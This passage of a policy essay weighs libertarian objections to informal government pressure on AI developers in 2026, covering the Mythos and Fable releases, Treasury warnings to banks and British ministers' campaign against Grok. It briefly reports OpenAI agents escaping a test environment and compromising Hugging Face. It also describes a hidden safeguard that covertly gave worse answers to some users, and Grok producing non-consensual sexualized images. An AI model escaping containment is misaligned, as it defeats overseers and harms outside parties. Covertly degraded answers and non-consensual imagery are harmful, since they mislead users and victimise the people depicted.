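Several writers have applied this reasoning to AI. In July 2023 seven companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including a promise of outside audits before release. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, called the agreement "anything but voluntary". They stress that executives traveled to Washington to sign, but the publicity of a White House ceremony was also a reason to go. They also speculate, without evidence, that the administration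 may have threatened companies that held back. Their stronger argument is that companies could face penalties for breaking the agreement, even though Congress had never given the Federal Trade Commission power to regulate its subject. An unnamed official at the agency told the Washington Post after the signing that breaking the commitments might count as a deceptive practice.

In the remarks published by the R Street Institute, Thierer called this kind of regulation soft law, a term for guidance, standards and agreements that are not legally binding. He expected officials to back them with intimidation because Congress was too dysfunctional to pass anything. After the June 2026 order, David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance argued in RealClearMarkets that AI companies now depend so much on government contracts that opting out of "voluntary" testing may not be a reasonable option.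 He cited banks, whose regulators' guidance often contains what he called a veiled command.

This argument is too broad. The government taxes, inspects or buys from nearly every large company, so if leverage alone turned a request into an order, officials could never ask such a company for anything, not even to fix a flaw the company would want to know about. Developers also cooperate for their own reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, noted in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026) that they submit models to Britain's AI Security Institute because they find its tests useful, and that CAISI's tests had so far carried no consequences.

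The critics need to show a threat, or a recent punishment that makes a threat unnecessary. They showed neither for the 2023 commitments. The request to OpenAI gives them a stronger case because it came so soon after the directive against Anthropic. In July, according to Axios, Altman told CNBC that "you really want to be confident in your safety claims", or else "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

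Thierer seems to object to the threats rather than the informality. In his 2024 testimony to a House subcommittee, he recommended continuing negotiations among companies, officials and others over standards that change with the technology. Such negotiations are also a form of soft law. In the same testimony, he attacked President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law meant to encourage production, to impose requirements on AI developers. The complaint is reasonable, but Biden at least published his order and named the statute, so a company could read the order and challenge it in court.

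Some economists have also feared that unsuccessful requests lead to compulsion. Arthur Burns (1965) warned that voluntary guideposts for wages and prices might end in federal controls. George Shultz, an economist who later served in Nixon's cabinet, shared this worry, and his *In an Emerging New World, Choose Economic Freedom* describes what followed. Congress gave the president power over wages and prices in August 1970. In June 1971 Burns, by then chairman of the Federal Reserve, privately urged Nixon to impose a six-month freeze. Nixon announced a 90-day freeze in August, and mandatory controls followed. Burns later ran a committee that limited dividend growth to 4% a year, and he described it as "a new instrument for jawboning".

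The story doesn't show that the guideposts caused the controls, because nine years, a war and considerable inflation came between them. The events of June 12, 2026 are better evidence for the economists' fear, since a binding order followed the officials' request within hours.

### What officials can know about a model

Hayek (1945) argued against central direction in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* on the grounds that nobody at the center knows enough. Much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, and it is scattered among millions of people. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises and tin users everywhere economize. Few of them need to know why the price rose, and no official has to work out who should use less.

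A decision to release an AI model depends on many such scattered facts, including how often a safety filter blocks honest work, how fast customers patch their software, what rivals already sell, and how quickly the developer's staff would notice misuse. Developers and customers know most of this. An insurer that had to pay for any damage would have a strong reason to estimate the danger correctly. An official has weaker reasons, and they mostly favor delay, because he will be blamed for a harmful model he let through but probably not for the benefits lost by delaying a good one. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, Chilson cited Trump's own complaint that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps too many advances from the people who need them.

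The June directive slightly supports the argument, since whoever drafted it either didn't foresee or didn't mind that an order about foreigners would also cut off Americans.

But Hayek allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, though he added that someone still has to choose them. Testing whether a model can break into a well-defended network is much closer to science than to knowing the local market for tin. Officials also have scattered knowledge of their own, about government computers and foreign spies. When US agencies tested Mythos, it found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive classified systems within hours, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Senator Mark Warner later told a hearing that, by the NSA director's account, Mythos had broken into almost all of them. Warner's account is secondhand, and a government test is not the same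 as an attack from outside, but no customer or insurer could have found this out.

The analogy also has a gap. Tin users economize because the price goes up. But when a new model makes a hospital's old software easier to attack, the model's users don't pay more for it, and the hospital may not hear about the danger until it is too late.

On the whole, Hayek's essay favors informing companies over ordering them. He wrote that the "man on the spot" should make the decision but that somebody has to give him the information he lacks about the wider world. An official does this by showing a developer the results of a classified test. An unexplained deadline, of the kind people close to Anthropic describe, gives the developer almost no information.

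### Favors for the well connected

According to Mowshowitz, Chilson thought the April request to hold back Mythos did little harm but worried about the precedent. He argued that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favor insiders. A startup and a large company would follow the same procedure under a published rule, but an informal system gives the large company an advantage because its chief executive can phone the Treasury Secretary.

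The best evidence for this is the phone call in which Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, reportedly stopped the May executive order. Few of the order's supporters could have made such a call.

The June directive looks suspicious too. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, said it seemed arbitrary and might even be corrupt. His *What Washington must do* listed well-connected people who gained from it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a large donor to Trump, and Josh Kushner, the brother of Trump's son-in-law, is a big investor in OpenAI. But a list of people who gained does not show why officials acted. Amazon, which is also on the list, had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its own model, which would be odd if officials were favoring the company, although this was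 a request and the directive to Anthropic was an order.

Writers at the Mises Institute, which promotes a strict version of free-market economics, put much of the blame on Anthropic. *Cronyism and Regulatory Capture*, published in Mises Wire, argues that AI companies have advertised their products for years by calling them dangerous. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 over fears of misuse, and in 2023 Altman suggested to Congress that the government license the most capable models. In the article's view, Anthropic's handling of Mythos and calls for stricter rules invited the government to tilt the market in the company's favor, and Anthropic ended up with a government it could not control. In an earlier remark quoted by the Washington Examiner, Sacks similarly accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture occurs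 when an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to regulate it.

A company's request for regulation is weak evidence of its motives, because both a cynic who wanted to burden smaller rivals and an executive who honestly feared his own product would ask for it. The Mises Wire article concedes that Amodei truly believes in the danger. It also observes that Anthropic, the company most in favor of regulation, has become the government's main target. That fits an old libertarian warning that businesses come to regret their alliances with the state, but if Anthropic was seeking the government's favor, it failed badly. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*, written from a similar point of view, describes the state taking control of companies whose technology has become critical, which is the opposite of regulatory capture.

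A company can ask for regulation without agreeing to whatever officials then do to it. Anthropic had asked for a process set out in statute, but officials instead called it and sent it a letter. Wiblin, who has long argued for more oversight of AI, made a similar point about Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, writing that these questions are not simply a matter of "more government good, less government bad".

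One reply to the complaint about favoritism is that formal regulation has the same problem. Friedman himself gave the classic evidence in *Capitalism and Freedom*. He noted that the pressure to license an occupation almost always comes from its own members, and he quoted a finding that three-quarters of licensing boards consisted entirely of license holders. An AI licensing board would need technical experts, many of whom would have worked for the companies they were judging. Publishing the rules would make favoritism easier to see, but the rules could still favor the companies that helped write them. Chilson may be right that informal power is worse, but nobody has measured the difference.

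### Slowing down while China does not

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in a Free Press column titled "How to Lose the AI Arms Race" that America's enemies would not put brakes on AI. After the June directive, he wrote there that such a move could cripple AI progress in the United States and around the world. He also disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. Cowen has defended technological progress since long before Anthropic existed, so he hardly adopted the position for the company's sake. But readers should know about the connection when he reports that Anthropic disputes the government's account of the flaw.

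Sacks made the competitive argument in more detail during a public quarrel with Amodei in August. He wrote that a regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and a handicap against China, which would not accept the same constraints. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) countered in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. In support of light regulation, Thierer noted that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies in 2024 were American, which he credited to America's light regulation in the 1990s, in contrast to Europe's heavier rules. Regulation may well be part of the explanation, but America also has deeper capital markets and a single large market with one main language, and his comparison cannot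 separate these factors.

How much a delay helps China depends on what officials delay. If they hold up a public release, the developer's researchers can still use the model to build the next one. The developer loses revenue and its customers lose the use of the product, which matters especially for a company that pays for its research out of sales. But the delay also keeps Chinese rivals from distilling the model. A delay of a few weeks, like the one OpenAI accepted in June, therefore probably does little to narrow the American lead. Sacks and Cowen would have a much stronger case if officials stopped the training of new models or held up every release for many months.

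The objection is stronger when Chinese models already have the dangerous capability. Anthropic reported that Kimi K2.7 was already capable of the exploit at issue in June, so taking Fable away from its users gave the public little protection.

The argument about China also gives little reason to object to jawboning in particular, because a slow statute would do more damage than a quick phone call. Sacks praised the June 2 order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), and ten days later he defended the action against Anthropic. He therefore opposed an agency that would make companies wait for approval but accepted an ultimatum bound by no rules. Someone who cares mainly about speed might prefer that arrangement, but it is hard to reconcile with Hayek.

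### When outsiders bear the risk

Friedman's defense of free markets assumes that a deal affects only the people who make it. "When you and I make a private deal, both of us benefit", he wrote in FEE, or else we wouldn't make it. That assumption doesn't fit a dangerous AI model well, because the model can harm people outside the deal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers and had made no deal to accept that risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious containment failures that summer, according to LawAI (2026).

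Libertarians argue, with good reason, that the victim can sue in ordinary cases like this one. If developers have to pay for the damage they cause, they will take care to avoid it, and the government doesn't have to decide which models are safe. Pressure over releases wouldn't have helped Hugging Face anyway, because the agents escaped during testing rather than after a launch.

Lawsuits work much less well when the possible damage exceeds everything the developer owns. Suppose releasing a model is worth $4 billion, mostly to the developer, and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, it can pay for at most a tenth of the damage.

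| | Loss if the catastrophe happens | Chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| For society | $10 trillion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| For the developer | $1 trillion at most | 0.1% | $1 billion at most |

The developer goes ahead with the release because it gains on average, but society as a whole loses $6 billion on average. These numbers are invented, and the true probability might be far lower. But the gap appears whenever the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Insurance narrows the gap only up to what insurers can pay, and no insurer could cover $10 trillion. If the catastrophe kills a large part of the population, many victims won't be alive to sue. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek wrote more generally that the price system fails when the owner of a property can't effectively be charged for the damage it does to others, and that governments must then find some substitute, such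 as direct regulation.

Some libertarians reject the premise. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction. It argues in part that markets also predict and steer events without anybody fully understanding or controlling them, and that they have brought prosperity instead of catastrophe. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks a system nobody fully understands must be deadly, but it does little to address the more ordinary danger that a criminal will use a model to attack a water plant. In a 2026 call with technology executives, Vice President JD Vance raised the possibility of attacks on small banks, hospitals and water treatment plants, the Al Habtoor Research Centre reported.

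Friedman conceded in FEE that in a "life and death emergency", if controls promised a sure way out, their harm might be worth accepting for the sake of survival. He thought 4% inflation came nowhere near such an emergency, but his exception might cover an AI model that could shut down hospitals. However, he also required that the remedy work, and withdrawing Fable was not much of a remedy if rival models could find the same flaws.

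The risk of catastrophe is a strong reason for the government not to leave AI developers alone, but it does much less to justify using informal pressure instead of law. If lawsuits can't make developers careful enough, Congress can require all of them to have their systems tested before release. Officials need to use informal pressure only when a danger arrives faster than any legal procedure can deal with it.

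### Where libertarians disagree

The economist Daniel Klein argued in Cato Unbound's *Economics and the Distinction between Voluntary and Coercive Action* (2007) that liberty should be a presumption in judging government policy, not an axiom. He would choose the freer of two policies but expect this rule to be wrong occasionally. His distinction offers a way to understand the disagreement within this camp, since people who treat liberty as a presumption can ask whether AI is one of the exceptions, while those who treat it as an axiom will reject an official role in AI safety whatever the danger.

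The Mises writers come closest to rejecting any official role. They oppose licensing and regard partnerships between government and business as a threat to liberty, even when the businesses ask for them. McGarry is less strict. He wrote in RealClearMarkets that honest and truly voluntary cooperation against cyberattacks was a worthy policy, as long as it did not become de facto regulation. A writer in the Washington Examiner defended CAISI's testing agreements as a light-touch early warning system.

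Others would rather have a statute than informal pressure. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner said that if AI needs regulation, Congress should pass a law with careful instructions for an agency. Londoño thinks FDA-style approval is deeply flawed and a bad fit for AI, yet he called the system of 2026 "somehow worse". He argued that an agency under a statute must give public reasons, base its decisions on technical grounds and allow appeals. In the White House's system, officials could restrict a model based on claims the public learned about only from the press, and the company had to negotiate in private to get the restriction lifted.

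Thierer also wants Congress to act, but mostly to limit government. His law would override state AI laws, rely on existing agencies, and avoid treating new AI services as guilty until proven innocent. He and Londoño both want a statute, but a law that sets safety tests would affect developers very differently from one that lets them go ahead.

Dean Ball concedes the most to the other side. EconTalk introduced him as the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Mowshowitz describes him as a classical liberal who opposes almost all technology regulation but makes an exception for catastrophic risks from AI. But Ball considers White House say-so one of the worst ways to decide which models a company may release, and he wants Congress to require independent audits. *The Federal AI Moat*, an article in the newsletter The Dossier, attacked the audit proposal as regulatory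 capture for Anthropic's benefit.

Most of these writers could agree that Lutnick should not have sent his letter of June 12, but not on what he should have been able to do instead. Londoño would presumably have let an agency restrict Fable if the agency published its reasons and gave Anthropic an appeal, while the Mises writers would have let Anthropic sell Fable.

### Whether the objection covers an official's opinion

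Suppose a senator who controls no contracts or investigations reads a safety report and says on television that a new model is too dangerous to sell. Most of the arguments above don't apply to him. He has issued no rule or command, and the company can ignore him, so in Hayek's terms he has done something close to putting up a signpost. If he is wrong, customers can compare his opinion with what the company and outside testers say.

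Libertarians who define coercion differently reach the same answer here. Hayek thought a person is coerced when his actions serve another's will instead of his own purposes, and he did not limit coercion to violence or the threat of it. A critic in Mises Daily with a stricter definition objected that Hayek's also covers peaceful conduct. Under the stricter definition, a senator who only talks coerces nobody, even if the company's sales fall by half. He does not seem to coerce anyone under Hayek's definition either, since the company is still free to carry out its own plans.

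The answer changes when the speaker can punish the company. If the Commerce Secretary says the same words, the company has to consider what he might do next. In RealClearMarkets, McGarry quotes James Madison's remark that an advisory government is "a contradiction in terms". Taken literally, this would forbid a president to say that a product is unsafe, and few libertarians would go that far. Under a more moderate version, officials with power over a company should say plainly that they will not use it to punish disagreement, and then keep their word, which is the opposite of what Kennedy did in the steel dispute.

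Friedman had another objection, which applies even when officials make no threats. He thought it wrong for them to urge businesses to show social responsibility at all. In *Capitalism and Freedom* he argued that a company's only social responsibility is to increase its profits within the rules, in open competition and without fraud. Executives who try to serve the public interest cannot know what it is, and nobody elected them to decide. He wrote that governments appeal to executives for self-restraint because those governments have failed to manage their own affairs. On this view, a president worried about AI should ask Congress for better rules and leave Amodei and Altman to follow them.

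Friedman's view of corporate power is awkward for anyone who wants to leave AI safety to the companies. He thought it intolerable for public functions to belong to people "who happen at the moment to be in charge of particular enterprises", and he expected that in a democracy the public would eventually take such decisions away from them. Anthropic's executives made this kind of decision when they determined by themselves that Mythos was too dangerous for the public and chose which companies could have it first.

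## The case for public warnings when AI firms act as independent powers

Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public relieved many people, though some of them disliked having to feel relieved. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published that April, pointed out that no regulator could have required the company's caution and no government could have stopped it from releasing the model to everyone. Friedman expected voters to take such decisions away from executives. Until they do, the officials who have to deal with the consequences can at least say publicly what they think.

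### From a private decision to a public warning

The argument for letting them do so has five premises:

1. An AI company decides by itself matters that affect everyone's security, such as who receives a model that can find flaws in the software of banks and hospitals.
2. No statute tells the company how to decide.
3. The company answers to its owners, and voters cannot remove its executives.
4. Officials know things that the company does not, and protecting the public is their job.
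5. A public warning leaves the company free to reply and carry on, and everyone else can judge who is right.

If all this is true, officials are entitled to warn the public about what a company is doing. On a stronger version of this argument, they have a duty to do so, because people can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about.

Mythos fits the first premise well. Anthropic alone picked the first users, and it committed $100 million to helping them secure their systems. An organization that Anthropic left out had nowhere to appeal. Just Security worried more about the next company, whose executives might release a model with the same capabilities quickly and widely. They might even publish its weights, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with a model in January 2025, and then nobody could withdraw the model.

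The claim that no statute governs these decisions needs qualification. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks from their models, though it doesn't say by how much, and enforcement was not due to start until August 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to disclose what their most capable models can do. Neither state law lets a regulator stop a release. But in June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable and Mythos offline, which showed that a government could stop Anthropic, at least until a court ruled otherwise. This weakens the case for warnings, because companies can't easily ignore officials who have just used that power.

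Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, worries about the lack of accountability and compares AI to a new constitution that a few private firms are writing without citizens. The comparison is somewhat overstated for a decision about access to a hacking tool. Carmakers also answer to their owners, and few people think this alone entitles a minister to lecture them. The lack of accountability matters only in combination with the first two premises, when a company's decision puts outsiders at risk and no law gives them a say.

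Anthropic talked to officials about Mythos before announcing it, so at first they presumably learned much of what they knew about the model from the company. Officials knew more than Anthropic did, however, about how well banks and government networks could withstand it. An official who only repeats a developer's claims adds his authority but no information, and he may be giving the developer free advertising. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has some sympathy for cynics who dismiss Anthropic's public warnings as marketing, but he accepts in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that the company's cautious release of Mythos was probably justified.

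The people who state the premises most forcefully usually want more than warnings. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that private companies should not decide unilaterally how to deploy capabilities that matter to national security, so he didn't think the White House's request to limit access to Mythos was necessarily bad. But he called it "an extremely sub-optimal solution", because officials had no authority to block a model and no stated threshold for trying to block one. He also predicted that Trump's supporters would like this kind of discretion much less under a Democratic president. A public warning avoids the first problem, since officials don't need authority to block a model in order to criticize its release. The missing threshold is still a problem, because developers who don't know what prompted a warning can't tell how to avoid another.

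In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Connor Leahy, the US executive director of the advocacy group ControlAI, argued that rules for AI should never come from the industry, because every sport separates the referee from the players. He wanted the government to have authority over AI despite doubts about its present abilities. But a referee enforces written rules, and an official who issues warnings without any is doing something closer to commentary. A referee also shouldn't have a stake in the match, and in the spring of 2026 the US government was both Anthropic's customer and its opponent in court.

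### Three different messages

Officials use the word "warning" for at least three messages, and the argument supports them to very different degrees.

| Message | What the official needs | Support from the argument |
|---|---|---|
| This product could harm you | Evidence of the danger, and listeners who can do something about it | Strong |
| This company's conduct is unacceptable | Evidence, and a standard that the official didn't invent for the occasion | Good if such a standard exists |
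| The state has the final say | A law that says so | Very little |

The case for warning people about a danger hardly depends on the company's independence. If a model can break into old hospital software, hospitals should hear about it whether the developer is a private company, a charity or a government laboratory. The duty to warn is strongest toward those who can act on the information, such as hospitals that can update their software or disconnect vulnerable machines. Most people who hear that a model can attack every major web browser can do little except install updates.

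Condemning a company is different because it requires a standard of good conduct. The company's independence helps explain why somebody outside it should judge its conduct, but doesn't supply that standard. The official can point to a law the developer broke, a published promise it ignored or something it did that all its competitors refuse to do, but if he simply dislikes the company's decision, he tells the public little more than his own preference.

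Ben Thompson's writing about Anthropic bears on the claim that the state has the final say. In March, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Defense Department over limits the company wanted on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), he argued at the time that if AI is powerful enough to deserve comparison with nuclear weapons, as Amodei has suggested, a private company can't expect to control how governments use it. Thompson presented this as a description of how power works and did not endorse the department's behavior. In *Higher Powers and Lower Macs*, he writes that power ends up with whoever can enforce their wishes, and he calls Anthropic's concerns legitimate but its position "intolerable".

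Thompson had new evidence in June, after Anthropic launched Fable with a hidden safeguard that gave worse answers to anyone using the model to develop frontier models. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Thompson inferred that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build such models, and therefore that it alone should have the final say over AI. He wrote that he feared a company so sure of its good intentions building something that could rival the power of nation states.

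The inference goes too far. A company can refuse to help its competitors without believing that they have no right to exist. Amodei had also called that month for mandatory testing and for a government power to block or reverse releases, according to Axios, and someone who wanted the final say would be unlikely to ask for that. But the hidden safeguard is a good example of the power Thompson fears, since a customer who received a deliberately worse answer would have had no way to notice. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in its technical documentation, and after criticism it apologized and made the safeguards visible on June 11, two days after the launch, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Openness led to a quick correction, and nobody has reported that officials had to request it.

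Even if Thompson is right about Anthropic, the final say in a constitutional government belongs to legislators and courts, not to a cabinet secretary. An official who claims it in a speech may not have that power, and he undermines the premise that the company is free to disagree with him.

### The Treasury's warning to the banks

On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of some of the largest American banks to the Treasury to discuss Mythos. They invited the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, as well as JPMorgan's, who could not attend. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that officials wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar future models and to take precautions.

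The warning was private at first. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) describes the meeting as closed-door, and the public heard of it a few days later from anonymous sources. Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, then confirmed the meeting on Fox News. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying that Bessent and Powell had gone through the risks with the bankers "to make sure that they were aware of them".

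Anthropic does not appear to have changed anything because of the meeting. It had already restricted the release on its own initiative, but Hassett described this as part of the government's response. He said on Fox News that Anthropic was "agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials "have figured everything out". The company may have promised this in its earlier talks with officials. Either way, Hassett had moved from warning the public about a danger to implying that the release would wait for the government. Less than three weeks later, news broke that the White House opposed wider access.

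Neither Bessent nor Powell is reported to have cited any legal power over Anthropic, but the government has a great deal of power over the banks. The Federal Reserve sends examiners into them, and regulators make them hold capital against cyberattacks and other operational risks. A bank chief who ignored the warning could expect questions about it later. So in the same meeting, the officials gave the banks information about Anthropic's product and came close to instructing them on their own defenses.

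Powell's presence probably made the warning more credible. The administration was already in court with Anthropic, and a warning from the Treasury alone might have looked like part of that dispute. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's participation showed that the concern was about the financial system. The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major banks on the same subject that Friday, which also makes a purely American political motive less likely.

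The warning fits the argument on most points. The officials knew about the banks' weaknesses, the banks could do something about them, and nobody accused Anthropic of misconduct. The choice of audience is harder to defend, because JPMorgan was already a Glasswing partner with access to Mythos, and the largest banks can afford the best security staff. A small bank or a hospital had to learn about the danger from the news. If officials have a duty to warn, they owed it at least as much to the organizations that were not invited.

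### British ministers and Grok

The British government's campaign over Grok was much harsher, and ministers conducted most of it in public. Grok is the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and is also available on his social network, X. In early January 2026, users were telling it to undress real people in photographs, and the results were appearing in public posts. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, analyzed more than 20,000 Grok images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women. About 2% appeared to be minors, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

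Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called the images appalling and told X to deal with them urgently. She gave her "full backing" to any enforcement by Ofcom, the communications regulator, LBC reported. X then limited image creation to paying subscribers, which Kendall called an insult on January 9. In her department's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool* (DSIT, 2026), she wrote that she "would remind xAI" of the legal power to block services in Britain.

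Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. The same day, Kendall (2026), in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, said charging for the tool amounted to "monetising abuse". She mentioned fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue and told X it need not wait for the investigation to end before acting. On January 14, Prime Minister Keir Starmer called Grok "disgusting" and said his government would not back down, according to Newswav's *Grok deepfake restrictions a ‘vindication’ for Starmer* (2026).

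X announced that day that Grok's account on the platform would no longer edit pictures for any user anywhere to put real people in revealing clothing. X would also stop people from generating such images in places where they were illegal. The British government claimed "vindication", according to The Star's *X to stop Grok AI from undressing images of real people* (2026).

Some outside pressure surely worked, but it is hard to say how much British ministers contributed. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok the weekend before, the European Commission had sharply criticized xAI, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on the day X gave way. X's promise to follow local law suggests it was concerned about legal risk as well as embarrassment.

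The change was also incomplete. Sexualized images had largely stopped appearing in public posts on X, but users could still get them from the chatbot privately. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

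The law behind Kendall's statement had gaps. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime, and the Online Safety Act gave platforms duties to deal with such material. Creating one became a crime only on February 6. On February 3, Ofcom (2026) explained that the act generally does not cover images a chatbot makes for a single user, unless they are pornographic, so it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It also said the law sets "a high bar" for blocking a site. Kendall had addressed her reminder about blocking to xAI, which makes Grok, but Ofcom's case was against X, the social network.

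Some of her demands had no binding rule behind them. She expected companies to follow Ofcom's recommendations on the safety of women and girls, and said that if they did not, "I am prepared to go further". This is jawboning in the strict sense. But she was presumably threatening to ask Parliament for a new law, which would need a public debate and a vote, and which companies could openly oppose.

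Kendall had a stronger basis for condemning X than most officials have for condemning an AI developer. Parliament had already outlawed sharing the images, and other companies' chatbots could refuse to make them. When Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, all three declined. Kendall also told the Commons that ministers were exercising "our sovereign power and responsibility to uphold the laws of the land". This was a mild assertion of the state's final say because she tied it to laws that Parliament had passed and a regulator would apply, whereas Hassett's remark about Anthropic referred to no law.

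### False alarms

Officials who warn early will often be wrong, and whether this matters depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of helping criminals rob banks, and a warning would prevent $2 billion in losses if it did. The warning is then worth $200 million on average. If it makes banks spend $50 million on extra security, officials should give it, even though nine in ten such warnings will turn out to be unnecessary.

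False alarms and calls to avoid the developer's products can reverse this result. If half the banks ignore officials because of past false alarms, the warning prevents only half the losses and its value falls to $100 million, even if protecting the banks that listen costs almost as much as protecting them all. After a few more false alarms, the warning isn't worth giving. If officials also tell the public to avoid the developer's products, the developer may lose $300 million in sales, which is more than the warning was originally worth. These numbers are invented, but the example gives officials a reason to focus warnings on how people can protect themselves rather than on who is to blame.

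The alarm about Mythos had a decent basis, because Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The basis for the June alarm about Fable looks much weaker, because cheaper models could find the same flaws.

### Warnings that nobody can appeal

A company can't appeal an official's speech the way it can appeal a fine. In its investigation of X, Ofcom has to gather evidence and issue a provisional decision, and X can then respond in full before the final one. By October 14, nine months after the investigation opened, the regulator was only starting to decide whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Kendall had told the Commons on the day it opened that X seemed "so unwilling to clean up its act". If Ofcom clears X, she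 has no obligation to retract that remark.

The delay is also the main reason for speaking early. A woman whose picture was circulating in January could not wait until October, and Kendall didn't need a ruling on X's systems to know that the images were vile. For the most part, she condemned the images, demanded their removal, and left the question of the company's guilt to the regulator.

She was less careful toward Ofcom itself. On January 9 she wanted an update "in days not weeks", and three days later she said the investigation must not take "months and months". Ofcom replied in February that such cases typically take months and that a fair process makes its decisions more likely to stand. A minister who publicly pressures an independent regulator weakens the independence that makes her criticism of the company tolerable.

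The right of reply is most useful when both sides can see the evidence. Anthropic could answer the June accusations by publishing its own tests of other models for readers to weigh, but it could not answer intelligence that officials withheld. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* argues that companies are now free only in name to release their models, because officials devise the standards in secret and enforce them at their own discretion. This is a serious objection to warnings from officials who can also restrict the product. Those officials could partly address it by showing the company the evidence, even if they can't publish it, and by correcting mistakes as prominently as they made them.

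### Reminders that are really threats

Kendall's reminder to xAI about the power to block services was formally a statement of British law. xAI's lawyers presumably knew the law already, so the reminder was useful mainly as a threat. Many official warnings contain similar reminders, and defenders of government speech can't justify them all by saying that ministers are entitled to their opinions.

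Some of these threats are still acceptable. Kendall named a penalty that Parliament had created for the kind of failure she was complaining about, and Ofcom and a court would have decided whether to impose it. Kennedy, by contrast, responded to a price increase by talking about antitrust inquiries and defense purchases. The Stimson Center makes a similar distinction about Mythos when it warns that officials can use risk measures as political leverage over companies. A listener can ask whether the penalty fits the conduct and whether someone other than the speaker would decide on it.

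Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, took a less direct approach. They publicly asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, arguing that the images broke the stores' terms of service, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The senators could not order a removal, and their letters gave reasons that anyone could check. But the same request would have been much more troubling from an official deciding an antitrust case against Apple, because Apple had not made the images and would have had little reason to risk anything for X.

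### Whether companies are careful enough already

If competition and the fear of lawsuits already make AI companies careful, officials have less to warn about. Anthropic held Mythos back though no law required it to, and the Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised the company's handling of the model as the kind of public-spirited process one would hope for. Three of xAI's competitors refused the Reuters requests without a minister having to name them.

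xAI faced the same competitors and many of the same laws, and behaved differently. The people in the pictures were mostly not its customers, so they could not punish it by taking their business elsewhere. They could sue or complain to regulators, but only after the pictures had spread. Its first response to the outcry was to keep selling the feature to subscribers. Market pressure seems to have restrained most of the companies most of the time, which is a good record for chatbots that draw bikinis and a poor one for models that could shut down a hospital, where a single careless developer is enough.

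Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that legal liability is necessary but should come with outside audits. She also thinks officials pay too much attention to public releases. Companies are in a hurry to launch, so last-minute checks are likely to be rushed, and a model that stays inside the company can still leak or be misused by staff. She proposes assessing each company's most capable models every quarter, whether or not they have been released. Officials can't warn anyone about a model they haven't seen, and in the United States they mostly see unreleased models when the developers agree to show them.

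## The case for voluntary agreements, and whether companies keep them

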